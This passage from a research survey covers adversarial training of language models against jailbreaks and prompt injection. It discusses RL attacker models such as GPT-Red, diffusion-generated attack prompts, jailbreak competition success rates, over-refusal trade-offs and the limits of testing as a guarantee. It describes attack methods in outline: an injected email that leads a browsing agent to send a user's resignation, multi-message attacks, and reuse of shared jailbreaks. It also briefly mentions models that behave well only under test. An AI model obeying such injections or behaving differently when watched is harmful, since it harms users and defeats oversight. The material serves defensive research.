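These gradient methods all need either a fixed target answer or an internal direction to push along. Neither suits a browsing agent, which reads web pages and acts on them for a user, because such an agent can go wrong gradually over many steps. Reinforcement learning can train the attacking model using only whether each attack worked in the end, making successful strategies more likely.

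OpenAI trained the agent in its Atlas browser against attacks written by a language model. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how this attacker can test an injection before finalizing it. A simulator runs the browsing agent on the injected page and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning, including reasoning that outside users can't see. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again. One successful attack used an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to their chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that still defeated it and released the new version to all Atlas users.

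The fullest account of this kind of training is the paper on GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI announced in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues trained it by self-play, in which attacker and defender learn at the same time. Each round starts with a task from OpenAI's ordinary training, such as searching the web or editing code. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as extracting private data, and may change a single search result, email or other tool output, or a few unprivileged files. It tests drafts on the defender, then submits one. If the attack breaks the rules, GPT-Red gets no reward. Otherwise the defender resumes its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task, so refusing everything is not a good strategy for the defender.

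Joint training is difficult partly because it requires optimising several properties of both models together, as Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. OpenAI's early runs used one defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths gave the attacker an incentive to find each one's weaknesses. In controlled experiments on a smaller model, Wallace and colleagues also compared self-play with training against attackers that didn't learn. Self-play produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest.

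Self-play uses by far the most computing power of these approaches. Training GPT-Red took about as much as the whole reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. In a replica of a public competition, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper.

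OpenAI then included GPT-Red's prompt injections in the training of GPT-5.6. The finished model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are placed in a user's own message, but these came from the same attacker that supplied the training examples. For more demanding tests, the team trained GPT-5.6 only on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each domain and every task involving agentic coding. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests. Wallace and colleagues note that grading errors can keep any model below 100%, but some of the shortfall is probably real. If so, what GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red carries over only partly to new situations.

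Reinforcement learning does not require attacks to resemble a fixed collection, but it depends on an attacker at least as inventive as the people it stands in for, and on scoring that catches every failure. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not.

### Distributional adversarial training

Three methods published in 2026 address weaknesses in the gradient-based approaches, which need less compute. Hu and colleagues observe that a model may resist an optimised string but comply when the same request is in the past tense. They trace this to two separate sources of error. The search may miss the worst change to a training prompt, or the training prompts may not represent well what people could write. Most research has focused on the search. Their method, distributional adversarial training, adds more representative prompts.

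The method finds attack prompts by working backwards from harmful answers. Most language models predict an answer from a prompt, but a diffusion language model can fill in gaps anywhere in a text, so it can also take an answer and propose prompts that might have led to it. The team took harmful answers for 100 forbidden behaviours, generated 1,000 prompts for each behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best on the model being trained. They then trained the model on these 1,600 prompts, using the embedding search described above.

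They compared the result with earlier methods on 100 other behaviours. These are the success rates against Llama-3-8B, in per cent:

| Training method | Optimised strings | Prompts by an attacking model | Many random variations | Prompts by a diffusion model | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Embedding perturbations | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Targeted latent training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
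| Token strings and embeddings combined | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Distributional training | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

In the "any attack" column, a behaviour counts as broken if at least one attack succeeded. On Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, 18% of behaviours were broken with the new method, compared with 75% with the best earlier method tested.

Both the diffusion model's prompts and the embedding search were necessary. Llama trained on the prompts without the search still failed 88% of the time against an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt. The choice of prompts also mattered. At equal helpfulness, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour gave 78% robustness to prompts from the diffusion model, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

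Hu and colleagues also prove that if the loss never exceeds $M$, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average (in total variation, a standard distance between probability distributions), then the average worst-case loss on the generated prompts is within $2M\varepsilon$ of the average on real prompts. But nobody can check that $\varepsilon$ is small, because nobody knows the true distribution of harmful prompts.

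The method's largest gain is against prompts from a diffusion model, which the team also used to make the training data, though for different behaviours. The same weights can look more than twice as vulnerable when somebody else runs the attacks. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues later tested the released models, at least one attack succeeded on 47% of behaviours for Llama, up from 36% in the original tests, and on 44% for Qwen, up from 18%. The results differed most for PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target model's answers. PAIR never succeeded against Qwen in the original tests, but it succeeded on 35% of behaviours in the later ones.

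### Target-free latent training

Chen and colleagues see a different gap in targeted latent training, which pushes the model towards one fixed harmful answer at a time and so mostly trains it to resist plain compliance. Real jailbreaks also produce harmful answers as role-play, as computer code or in other languages.

Their attacker has no target answer. It learns a whole set of directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$, adds each in turn to the hidden states at an early layer, and measures the average shift $c_k$ that each one causes at a later layer, where they expect the model's behaviour to take shape. It then maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix $C=[c_1,\dots,c_K]$, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and satisfies

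$$\lVert C\rVert_*\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert c_k\rVert_2$$

The two sides are equal only when all the shifts are perpendicular. Two identical shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while two perpendicular shifts of the same length have a nuclear norm of 2. The attacker therefore does best with directions whose effects are large and differ from one another. In the outer update, the model learns to refuse harmful requests under every direction and to answer harmless ones as it did before.

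The team tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, training and running them on a single graphics processor in most experiments. They report a harmfulness score from an automatic judge, not a success rate. The clearest improvement was against an attack that disguises requests as code. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original model scored 23.3, the four earlier methods scored between 18.9 and 20.2, and the new method scored 6.3. Results on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were similar, but on Llama two earlier methods did better than the new one against an attack that uses worked examples.

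An ablation supports the explanation, since training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, while a single targeted direction did much worse. Variety thus seems to matter more than quantity. Refusals of harmless prompts still rose, from 5.6% to 12.5% on Qwen, although the other methods raised them further. The training data included harmless borderline prompts from the benchmark used to measure these refusals, which probably limited the rise. Chen and colleagues concede that adding a vector to a hidden state explores only nearby states, however many vectors they use.

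### Adversarial self-distillation

The remaining gap appears after an answer has begun. Akhondzadeh and colleagues took a Qwen model that had undergone distributional training and made it continue from the opening words of a compliant answer. Without those words, the model nearly always refused. When the first eight tokens were supplied, it no longer refused directly. It sometimes complied, but more often it broke down into repetition or stopped.

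The usual loss explains why. It raises the probability of each token in one refusal and lowers that of each token in one harmful answer. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that, if a model could set its behaviour independently at each point in an answer, two models could have the same training loss even though one always returned to refusing after a compliant opening and the other never did. Real networks share parameters between these situations, so the proof shows only that the loss does not rule out such a failure. The Qwen model's refusals are consistent with this, however. In 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests, it gave the same reply 99.66% of the time, because it had learned to produce that sentence rather than to judge the request.

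Their alternative uses two copies of the model. One copy, the student, receives the attacked prompt and writes an answer. A frozen copy, the teacher, receives the original request without the attack, along with the student's answer so far. If a jailbroken tutoring chatbot has begun "Here is your essay", the teacher sees that a pupil has openly asked for an essay, and may favour a continuation that turns the answer into an outline. At each position, training reduces

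$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the next token $v$. The penalty is largest for tokens that the student favours and the teacher considers unlikely. Because the student wrote the answer, the corrections come at the places where it actually goes wrong. This only works if the teacher refuses reliably, and for Llama the team had to add an instruction telling it to refuse.

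After five rounds on Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 14% of behaviours, compared with 44% for distributional training in the same tests. After seven rounds on Llama-3-8B, the figure was 8%, compared with 47%. The team chose the seventh round because it had the lowest rate of the rounds they had fully tested, so the Llama figure makes the method look slightly better than it is. The search again takes a lot of compute, with about 228,000 attack attempts in each Llama round.

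Helpfulness fell sharply. The Qwen model answered 31% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 84% for the original model and 50% after distributional training. The Llama model answered 44%, about the same as after distributional training. Attacks on Qwen may therefore have succeeded less often partly because the model refused more prompts of every kind. Akhondzadeh and colleagues say further measurements would be needed to distinguish this from better judgement.

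All three methods have results only on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters released in 2024 or earlier. It is unknown whether they would help a much larger model that reasons at length and uses tools.

### What the laboratories disclose

The laboratories' accounts of their own training mostly cover prompt injection. GPT-Red also practised jailbreaks, but Wallace and colleagues describe using only its prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. These sources therefore give much less detail about how companies train their current models to refuse dangerous requests from users.

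Google DeepMind gives the most usable description of how to build the training data, and it published the calendar result, in which its own training barely helped. Wallace and colleagues are similarly open about their algorithm, rewards and threat model, but they give computing power only relative to OpenAI's other training runs. They also say that GPT-5.6 trained on "a set of prompt injection attacks" without giving the size of the set. Their paper says this work first reached production models with GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's announcement says it was GPT-5.3.

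Anthropic describes its method in two sentences of a post about Claude Opus 4.5. It places prompt injections in simulated web content during reinforcement learning and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. The post doesn't say who or what writes the injections, or how many there are.

Evidence that the training itself made the difference is also scarce. OpenAI gave no success rates when it described the new Atlas agent, and a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says normal capabilities were unaffected, but the text of the announcement gives no numbers. OpenAI sensibly keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it, but this also means outsiders can't repeat the work or test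 OpenAI's models against GPT-Red, the attacker used to train them.

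## How much robustness it buys, and what it costs

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, data and much else, so a fall in successful attacks from one release to the next doesn't show how much adversarial training contributed. Controlled comparisons, which test the same model with and without the training, do measure its effect, but nearly all of them use small models. Tests of deployed products cover the systems people use, but those systems also include filters and monitors, so adversarial training accounts for only part of the results.

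### Controlled comparisons

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports an early comparison of this kind, run at Redwood Research. The system had to continue a story without injuring any characters. A language model wrote the continuations, and a classifier discarded those it judged to contain an injury. Contractors then wrote passages with injuries that the classifier would miss. At first they worked by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased their successful passages to produce more. Later they used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

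The team trained every classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, removing one ordinary passage for each adversarial one they added, so a larger dataset can't explain the improvement. Contractors working without the tool needed 20 minutes on average to find a failure in the first classifier and 44 minutes in the last. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes to 26. The failures they still found tended to be less blatant, and more of them involved injuries that the text only implied.

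An ordinary test would not have shown this improvement, because the first and last classifiers each let through 2 of 2,447 injuries on passages that nobody had designed as attacks. But Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries to stand in for catastrophes, where even one failure is too many. By that standard, a classifier that a contractor can defeat in 44 minutes offers little protection.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran a much larger set of comparisons in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). The team adversarially trained models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Most of the models only classified text, for example as spam or not spam, which makes it easy to tell whether an attack has worked. The attacks added a short optimised string to the text. In each round of training, the team attacked the current model, added 200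 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained it on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and ordinary examples.

After five rounds of adversarial training, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

Increasing model size alone was a much less reliable way to improve robustness than adversarial training. Without adversarial training, a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Larger models learned more from each round of adversarial training, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness. But each example took more computation to process, and the total was higher.

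Howe and colleagues also asked who gains when both sides spend more. For spam classifiers of each size, they measured how much computation $A$ an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent $D$ on adversarial training. The results roughly follow

$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who quadrupled their compute would force the attacker only to double theirs. So when both sides double their compute, the attacker succeeds more often. But the curves move in the defender's favour as models grow. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from classifiers that are tiny by current standards, and the team notes that a more efficient way of finding attacks during training, such as a search in the model's hidden states, could change the slopes.

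Chatbots are harder to protect than spam filters. Even after distributional adversarial training of Llama-3-8B, at least one attack worked on more than a third of forbidden behaviours.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, followed one model, Tulu 3, through its stages of training, and compared another, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had undergone extra reinforcement learning for safety. Neither is a pure test of adversarial training, but both show what safety training does to a model that otherwise stays the same. These are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded within ten queries:

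| Model | Optimised strings | Prompts rewritten by an attacking model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 before fine-tuning | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After training on demonstrations | 31 | 42 | 50 |
| After training on preferences | 52 | 75 | 67 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54 | 79 | 90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 98 | 86 |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 67 | 75 | 83 |

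Tulu 3 was most robust after its first stage of fine-tuning, and the later stages undid much of the gain. A developer who measures robustness halfway through training may therefore overestimate how robust the finished model will be. Of the three kinds of attack on Qwen3-4B, safety training helped against two and made the model much more vulnerable to the third.

Success rates also don't distinguish attacks that need little computation from those that need a lot. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor, the effort needed to break a system, from computer security, and measure it by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses. Safety training raised the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate by about 43% for the rewriting attack and about 16% for the templates. These increases are small enough that a patient attacker could still run the attacks on a laptop.

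### Deployed systems

In March and April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a security company, invited the public to attack 22 anonymous models working as agents. Participants tried to get them to do 44 forbidden things. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, or about 3.4%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates that Gray Swan put between 1.47% and 6.49%, and attacks designed for one model often worked on others.

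Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that about half of attacks succeeded within ten tries. That figure comes from developers' reports on their own models shortly after release, and it covers some models that appeared after the competition had ended, including GPT-5. It is therefore separate from the success rate in the live competition, though both draw on research around that competition.

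Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives newer results, from a challenge that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the most robust of the 24 ranked models, and in 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least robust. The totals listed with the challenge, 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%), cover 26 models, two more than the ranking.

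The fall in the attack success rate from 3.4% in 2025 to 2.8% in 2026 is weak evidence of progress, because the models and the forbidden behaviours changed. Gray Swan also now counts each user message as an attempt. An attack that succeeds on the fifth message therefore counts as four failures and one success, which makes the rate lower than if Gray Swan counted whole conversations. The 38-fold difference between the best and worst models is more informative, because participants attacked them in the same contest.

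Gray Swan also runs its own tests of safeguards against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In these tests, a single attack broke the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% of the time for biological weapons. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026, a day before Gemini 4 Neon.

Other testers measure how much an attacker must spend. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the price of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one that covered every domain tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools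 would cost more than $14,000. These prices assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team tests safeguards for leading laboratories, measures a model's robustness by how long his team must work to break it. The team broke one model in about ten minutes, using a public attack they already knew. A second model, released six months later, took more than seven hours. They had still broken every model they had tried.

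None of these figures show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training. Davies attributes it mainly to companies' targeted investment in extra training and in separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations, and sees little sign that greater intelligence alone made models robust. His best evidence is a single model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse, where the company had concentrated its effort, but only ten minutes on other harmful topics. Greater intelligence should have helped with both. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the classifiers.

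The same problem affects rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that tests proprietary models through their makers' services but runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without safety classifiers. This is sensible, because a real attacker could also run an open-weight model without them. But a proprietary model might score higher because it was trained better or only because its maker's service has good classifiers.

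Franco (2026) found in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* that automated attacks succeeded 8.19% of the time against Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 2.72% against its predecessor, Fable 5, although a different attacking model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1. Under the strongest attack, the success rate was 5.0% for Fable 5 and 8.5% for Opus 4.8, but most of Fable 5's apparent advantage came from replying less often. It replied to 56% of the attempts, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91%. Among prompts that drew a reply, the success rates were 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

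### From one attempt to many

A success rate of 0.3% sounds close to safe, but an attacker can usually try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The lowest, average and highest rates from the November 2026 challenge then give these results:

| Success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
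|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 2.8% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 11.4% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after 6 attempts at the highest rate, 25 at the average and 231 at the lowest. When $p$ is small, cutting it to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. This can help a lot against people who give up easily. A pupil who wants an essay may stop after five refusals, and making 231 attempts would take longer than writing the essay. It helps less against an automated attacker, which can send thousands of messages and loses little by failing.

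Real attempts aren't independent, and this can make the table either too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Growth is slower partly because some requests are much harder to get past a model than others. Suppose a tenth of requests succeed 28% of the time and the rest never succeed. The average is still 2.8% per attempt, but a request picked at random has only a 9.6% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, and that chance never exceeds 10% with more attempts. Any variation in success rates between requests slows growth, because $1-(1-p)^n$ flattens out as $p$ rises, so the easy requests gain less from repetition than the formula implies.

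In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) found this pattern in small open models with up to 10,000 variations of each request. The easy requests succeeded first, leaving the hard ones, and further attempts achieved less and less. Repeating the same failed idea also adds little. In Franco's tests, an attacking model that rewrote its prompts after each refusal usually succeeded within one or two rewrites or not at all.

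Participants also vary in skill. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in the November 2026 totals broke any model. The chance of success per attempt may be well below 2.8% for someone who broke none, and far higher for an expert.

Attackers' success can also grow faster than in the table, because they can learn from failed attempts. Wallace and colleagues tested the same attacking model in two ways, with the same number of queries. In one test its attempts were independent, and in the other it could see how the target had responded to earlier ones. It succeeded more often when it could see those responses, and the difference was clearest with many queries. The attacker had no special training for the task.

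Attacks can also succeed more often when they are spread over several messages. Cisco reports that single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time, while multi-message attacks succeeded 24.68% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16%. The two models look nearly equal on single-message attacks alone, but multi-message attacks worked more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. Three Amazon Nova models showed the opposite pattern and resisted multi-message attacks better than single-message ones.

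Attackers also share what they find. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks that worked on one model also worked on another. Someone who copies a successful attack from a public forum has much better odds than 2.8%, even on the first attempt, because others have already made the failed attempts that came before it.

This may help explain why developers report that attacks succeed within ten attempts about half the time. At the 2025 competition's average success rate of 3.4%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success only about 30% of the time. The numbers come from different tests, so the comparison is loose, but it shows why a developer should measure success over many attempts directly instead of calculating it from the average.

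### Accuracy and data

Making image classifiers more robust lowers their accuracy on ordinary pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that for some problems, no training method could avoid this loss.

Suppose every example has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature, also +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. Each example also has 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature is 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a single one is almost useless for predicting the label. But their average has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise. A classifier trained to maximize accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

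Now suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.06. This is tiny compared with the noise, but it can turn an average of 0.03 into −0.03. The weak features then point to the wrong label, and a classifier that relies on their average is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is too large for the attacker to reverse, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without an attack. It gives up almost five points of ordinary accuracy in exchange for robustness.

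A cleverer combination of features can't avoid the choice. Once the attacker has reversed the weak features of a typical +1 example, it looks exactly like a −1 example whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Such misleading examples make up 5% of the ordinary data. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can make mistakes on only 1% of the data, so it must label at least four fifths of the misleading examples correctly. It will then mislabel at least four fifths of the typical examples under attack, and its robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's ordinary error rate is $\delta$, then

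$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

This proves that the trade-off can exist, but doesn't show whether it exists for photographs. The bound depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong. As $p$ approaches 1, the bound no longer constrains the classifier, which can be both accurate and robust. People recognise slightly altered photographs about as well as ordinary ones, which suggests that reliable features exist and that current training methods don't find all of them.

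The record on CIFAR-10 partly fits that view. In the almost ten years since Mądry and colleagues' network, robust accuracy has risen a great deal, while the loss of ordinary accuracy has shrunk only from about 8 percentage points to about 6.

Much of the remaining difficulty may come from a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a simple problem in which two classes form overlapping clouds of points. They proved that a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions. This lower bound applies to every learning method.

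The linear classifier with weights $w$ gives some intuition for this. When it is trained on few examples, its weights have random errors, which largely cancel on an ordinary input. But an attacker can shift every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, which reduces the margin by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. More examples reduce these errors and leave the attacker less to exploit.

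Results in practice match the theory. Howe and colleagues cite several studies in which image classifiers became more robust when researchers added unlabelled data. The leading CIFAR-10 model also trained on thousands of times more images than the dataset contains.

Neither result transfers directly to language models. In the controlled comparisons above, adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text, and Ziegler and colleagues' raters judged the filtered stories almost as good as unfiltered ones. A text classifier may be able to be both robust and accurate because its ordinary task is easy. In a chatbot, any loss of ordinary performance is more likely to show up as refusals.

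### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A chatbot that refused everything would withstand every jailbreak, so a jailbreak success rate means little without an over-refusal rate. Artificial Analysis therefore combines the two in its index, testing each model on harmful and harmless requests of the same type. It gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

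The right balance between blocking attacks and answering legitimate requests depends on how often each kind of request occurs. Suppose one request in a thousand is a harmful attack, and extra training cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 5% while raising over-refusal by one percentage point. Out of a million requests, the training prevents 50 harmful answers but makes the model refuse about 10,000 more legitimate requests. That could be well worth it if the 50 answers concern biological weapons, but a terrible trade-off if they concern school essays.

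The largest measured losses come from small research models. After adversarial self-distillation, for example, a Qwen model answered fewer than half as many harmless but alarming-sounding prompts as before. Such tests use prompts chosen to provoke refusals, so refusal rates in everyday use would be much lower.

OpenAI reports a better outcome for GPT-5.6. The company acknowledges that a model can appear safer just by doing less. It says it designed tasks to check for over-refusal and found no sign that the gains came from refusing legitimate requests. It gives no rates, so readers can't tell how large a change the tests would have detected. The claim is plausible for prompt injection, where the right response is usually to finish the user's task and ignore the attacker. Training against jailbreaks, by contrast, teaches the model to refuse the user, so a mistaken refusal directly denies someone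 an answer.

The same error rate can matter more in one product than another. Ziegler and colleagues' filter rejected 25.5% of harmless continuations before adversarial training and 24.5% afterwards, so the training did not make it reject more harmless text. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be close to useless, but a similar rate did little damage here because the system wrote another continuation and the reader never saw the rejected one.

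### Computation and labour

The amount of computation that adversarial training needs varies enormously. In Howe and colleagues' tests on spam, adversarial training with 0.001% of the computation used for pre-training cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to below 10%. Attacking each email took a tenth as much computation as the whole of that training, so at this small scale, an attacker targeting more than ten emails would need more computation than the defender.

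OpenAI's huge training run for GPT-Red is at the other extreme, and it trained only the attacker. The resulting gains are large, but they are measured between successive products, so they include the effects of every other change between them. According to OpenAI, one class of attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

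Human attackers can be cheap. The 2025 competition paid $171,800 in prizes, less than $3 per successful attack, though many participants presumably also competed for fun or reputation. But successful attacks become more expensive to collect as the model improves. When Ziegler and colleagues' contractors needed twice as long to find a failure, each new training example also cost twice as much.

Developers also have to keep repeating adversarial training. OpenAI has trained a series of stronger attacking models over six months and used them on each new production model in turn, because new models and new uses create weaknesses that the earlier attacks did not cover.

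## The difference between passing tests and having a guarantee

If repeated adversarial training reduced a model's measured attack success rate to zero, that would be a remarkable result. It would still not be a safety guarantee, because a guarantee also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

### The parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee has four parts:

- The property is what the system will or will not do.
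- The scope is the inputs the claim covers, given as a set or through a threat model.
- The strength is either "never" or "with at most a stated probability".
- The assumptions are whatever else must be true for the claim to hold.

After one step of adversarial training, the two-input linear classifier has a complete guarantee. It gives the label +1 (the property) to every point within 0.5 of (1, 1) in each coordinate (the scope), without exception (the strength), provided the computer does the arithmetic correctly (the assumption).

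For "Our chatbot does not write pupils' essays" to be a guarantee, the school's supplier would have to define an essay and say whose messages the claim covers and how many attempts a pupil may make. A fuller version might be that the chatbot will write an essay in at most one conversation in a thousand, as long as pupils keep writing the kinds of message they wrote last term. The scope of a guarantee matters as much as its strength. The supplier could probably guarantee that the chatbot never writes an essay in reply to an empty message, but that wouldn't help the school.

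"Never" is a difficult word to use about language models. They usually pick each token at random, and the standard formula gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. Any text, however harmful, therefore has some tiny chance of appearing in reply to any prompt. Unless the developer rules out unlikely tokens or filters the output, the most that a guarantee can offer is a limit that holds for each input separately:

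$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{S}}\;P(\text{harmful output}\mid x)\le p$$

This is much stricter than a limit on the average over inputs, because an attacker can choose the worst $x$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$ and use it repeatedly.

### Three claims about attacks

Developers and their critics often talk past each other because three quite different claims can all sound like "the model is robust".

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still happen |
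|---|---|---|
| Nobody found an attack | A search that failed | Any number of attacks that the search missed |
| Failures have at most a stated probability over a stated distribution of inputs | A random sample from that distribution | Rare inputs that fail every time |
| No attack exists in a stated set | A proof, or a check of every input in the set | Attacks from outside the set |

Empirical robustness, which measures how well a model withstands the attacks that testers tried, supports the first claim. Certified robustness is an example of the third. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that an attacker only has to show one way past a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

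### The argument that testing cannot give a guarantee

The case against treating adversarial training as a guarantee has four premises.

1. A guarantee must cover every input in its scope, either individually or through a stated distribution.
2. Training and testing reach only a sample of those inputs.
3. Good results on a sample limit what can happen elsewhere only if some assumption connects the sample to the rest.
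4. No proof method can currently establish such an assumption for general-purpose AI.

It follows that adversarial training and testing do not currently guarantee the safety of general-purpose AI. Each premise faces a serious objection.

One objection to premise 1 is that engineers in other fields manage without covering every case. People board aircraft although nobody has proved that no part will break, and regulators approve drugs on the results of trials. This is a good reason not to insist on "never", which is why the definition above allows a stated probability instead. But statistics work for a bridge because engineers can measure the loads it will carry, and those loads don't depend on where the bridge is weak. Attackers deliberately search for a model's weaknesses. Every copy of a model also has the same parameters, so an attack that works on one copy will probably work on millions.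 Statistical assurance is therefore reasonable for ordinary use but much less so for deliberate attacks. Defence in depth, which uses several safeguards so that one may stop what another misses, follows the engineers' approach of accepting some risk and trying to reduce it.

Premise 2 applies even to adversarial training, which searches for the worst inputs instead of picking them at random. With a deep network, unlike the linear classifier, nothing shows that the search has found the worst input. Developers can't check every input either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. A machine that tested a billion prompts a second for the age of the universe would get through fewer than $10^{27}$ of them. Kinds of attack and harm that are missing from the training examples also bear on this premise, because they are where the sample has the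 fewest inputs.

The usual reply to premise 3 is that trained models behave fairly regularly, so success against many varied attacks is good evidence about the next one. All science extrapolates this way, and it worked fairly well for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained image classifier, which lost only three points under a much stronger test. But the regularity has to hold for the worst input as well as for typical ones, and their network trained on one-step attacks failed completely against a better search. A model that behaves well only when it is being trained or tested would be a more serious problem for this reply, because passing any number of tests would reveal little about its behaviour in use.

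Premise 4 describes the present, and better proof methods could make it false. Bengio notes in the interim report that mathematical guarantees might hold even outside the conditions in which developers trained and tested a system, whereas testing can't guarantee anything beyond those conditions. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on what can now be proved. Some guarantees don't depend on the model at all. If ordinary software denies an agent permission to send email, the agent can't send any, even if an attacker persuades it to try.

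A more damaging objection to premise 4 is that the connecting assumption doesn't have to come from a proof. When testers sample at random from the inputs a system will actually receive, the random sampling justifies generalizing from the sample to the rest. The argument therefore leaves room for statistical guarantees about a fixed distribution of inputs. If these count as partial guarantees, Bengio's statement that no existing method gives even partial guarantees is too strong, though in practice they cover less than they appear to.

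### What 10,000 clean tests establish

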